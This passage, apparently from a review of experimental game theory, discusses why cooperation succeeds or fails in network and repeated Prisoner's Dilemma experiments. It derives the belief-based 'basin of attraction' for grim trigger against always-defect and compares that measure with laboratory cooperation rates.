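By this stricter test, the 16-player lattice was not favourable to cooperation. The Spanish lattice was, so population size can't explain why cooperation failed there. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, so their study has two independent observations, and that its teenage players may have experimented more than older players would.

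The fitted probabilities support the second point. Spanish students surrounded by cooperators defected 42 percent of the time after cooperating, compared with 5 percent in the favourable conditions on the rings. Random switching breaks up clusters, so it raises the ratio that cooperation needs. Rand and colleagues calculate that a switching rate of 5.1 percent raises it from 4 to 4.99 for players with four neighbours. But they also suggest that people may experiment more because a game looks unpromising. If so, low cooperation could also cause some of the switching.

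A fixed network doesn't reliably sustain cooperation in newer experiments either. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation averaged about 70 percent across all conditions in the first round. After 15 rounds, it was 43 percent in groups on fixed networks and 57 percent in groups that received random recommendations for changing their links.

None of these network experiments measured a basin directly. Players chose their own first moves, and on average between half and about four fifths of them cooperated, so few if any groups started near full defection. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists the share of first cooperators and their positions in the network among the possible reasons why experiments and models disagree. To test this, experimenters would have to start some groups near full cooperation and others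 near full defection, or choose who cooperates first. Rand and colleagues suggest placing artificial players with fixed strategies on the network, which would make such starts possible.

A Stag Hunt would be a better game for this test than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has two basins even without a network. Experiments on such coordination games have so far mostly shown that people don't always settle on the outcome that is best for everyone.

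### A basin made of beliefs

Experimental economists use "basin of attraction" for a different quantity, defined for two people who play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. After each round, the game continues with probability d. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and mutual defection earns 0. The extra gain from defecting against a cooperator is g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l. In the notation of the earlier sections, g = T − 1 and l = −S.

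The measure considers only two strategies. One always defects. The other, called grim trigger, cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Two grim players earn 1 in every round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d). In every other pairing, both players defect from the second round on, so only the first round matters. The expected totals are:

| Own strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
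|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/(1 − d) | −l |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Suppose a player believes that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p. Grim trigger is the better choice if

p/(1 − d) − (1 − p)l > p(1 + g).

Collecting the terms with p and multiplying by 1 − d gives

p > (1 − d)l / (1 − (1 − d)(1 + g − l)).

The right-hand side is the size of the basin of always defecting, since defecting earns more for every belief p below it. With g = l = 1 and d = 0.75, the size is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so cooperating earns more if the partner is more than one-third likely to do the same. With d = 0.5 it is 1, so cooperating earns as much as defecting only if the partner is certain to cooperate. If d is below g/(1 + g), defecting earns more even against a partner who is sure to play grim trigger, and the size is set to 1.

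The table of totals is a Stag Hunt whenever d is above g/(1 + g). Multiplying its entries by 1 − d gives R = 1, P = 0, T = (1 + g)(1 − d) and S = −l(1 − d), and putting these into the well-mixed threshold formula S/(S + T − 1) gives the same expression. The number is therefore also the threshold fraction in a large well-mixed population whose members use only these two strategies and copy whichever earns more.

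The basins in the network models are sets of starting states, whereas the basin of always defecting is a set of beliefs that one player might hold about one partner. It involves no network or copying, and it doesn't predict how a group's behavior will change from a given starting state.

### How well the belief basin predicts cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette used this measure in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* to explain why cooperation varied so much between games where it could be an equilibrium. For a broader test, their *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. People in these experiments can learn because they play many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time.

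Participants cooperated more when the basin of always defecting was at most one half, and the difference grew with experience. In the first repeated game, 54 percent cooperated in the opening round when the basin was at most one half, and 36 percent when it was larger. By the seventh game, the figures were 56 and 16 percent. By the fifteenth, the size of the basin mattered only below one half, where a basin smaller by 0.1 was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation.

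Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) fitted this relationship to the 16th to 20th games played by 996 participants in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*. The table compares their estimates with the share of players who would cooperate if beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. That share is one minus the basin size.

| Basin of always defecting | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds | Share cooperating if beliefs were spread evenly |
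|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The measure ranks these games correctly, but people cooperate less in each than evenly spread beliefs would imply. Cooperation also varies widely among games rated favourable to it. With d = 0.875, 86 percent of players opened the seventh game by cooperating when g and l were both 1/3, which gives a basin of defection of 0.05. Only about a third did when g was 0.5 and l was 3.5, which gives a basin of 0.35.

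Considering only two strategies is a simplification, but a fairly reasonable one. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, three strategies account for most of the data: always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the measure also accounts for an important part of the differences in early cooperation between games in which players know in advance how many rounds they will play.

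Vespa and colleagues tested the measure in larger groups. A player benefited only if all the others cooperated, so if each of them cooperates independently with probability p, they all do with probability p^(N − 1). With d = 0.75 and a cost of cooperating equal to the gain from joint cooperation, the basin of always defecting is 1/3 for two players and 0.69 for four. With the cost cut to one ninth of that gain, the basin is 1/3 for four players and 0.69 for ten. All four comparisons in which the basins differed came out as predicted. Groups of different sizes with equal basins had similar levels of later cooperation. First-round choices fitted less well, so the measure was better at predicting whether groups sustained cooperation than whether individuals tried to cooperate.

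Because the basin is a set of beliefs about what others will do, experience can move people across its edge. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, a player whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next. If most players in a session begin near the edge, a few early encounters could push the whole session towards cooperation or defection. This resembles the threshold in a well-mixed Stag Hunt, but here the quantity that changes is how much players expect one another to cooperate.

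Conversation can do the same much faster. Vespa and colleagues studied a game in which, without messages, fewer than 1 percent of later choices were cooperative. When participants could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95 percent cooperated in the first round and 80 percent of later choices were cooperative. The payoffs, the number of players and the chance of continuing stayed the same, so the basin was the same size. When they changed the chance of continuing so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, messages no longer led to lasting cooperation.
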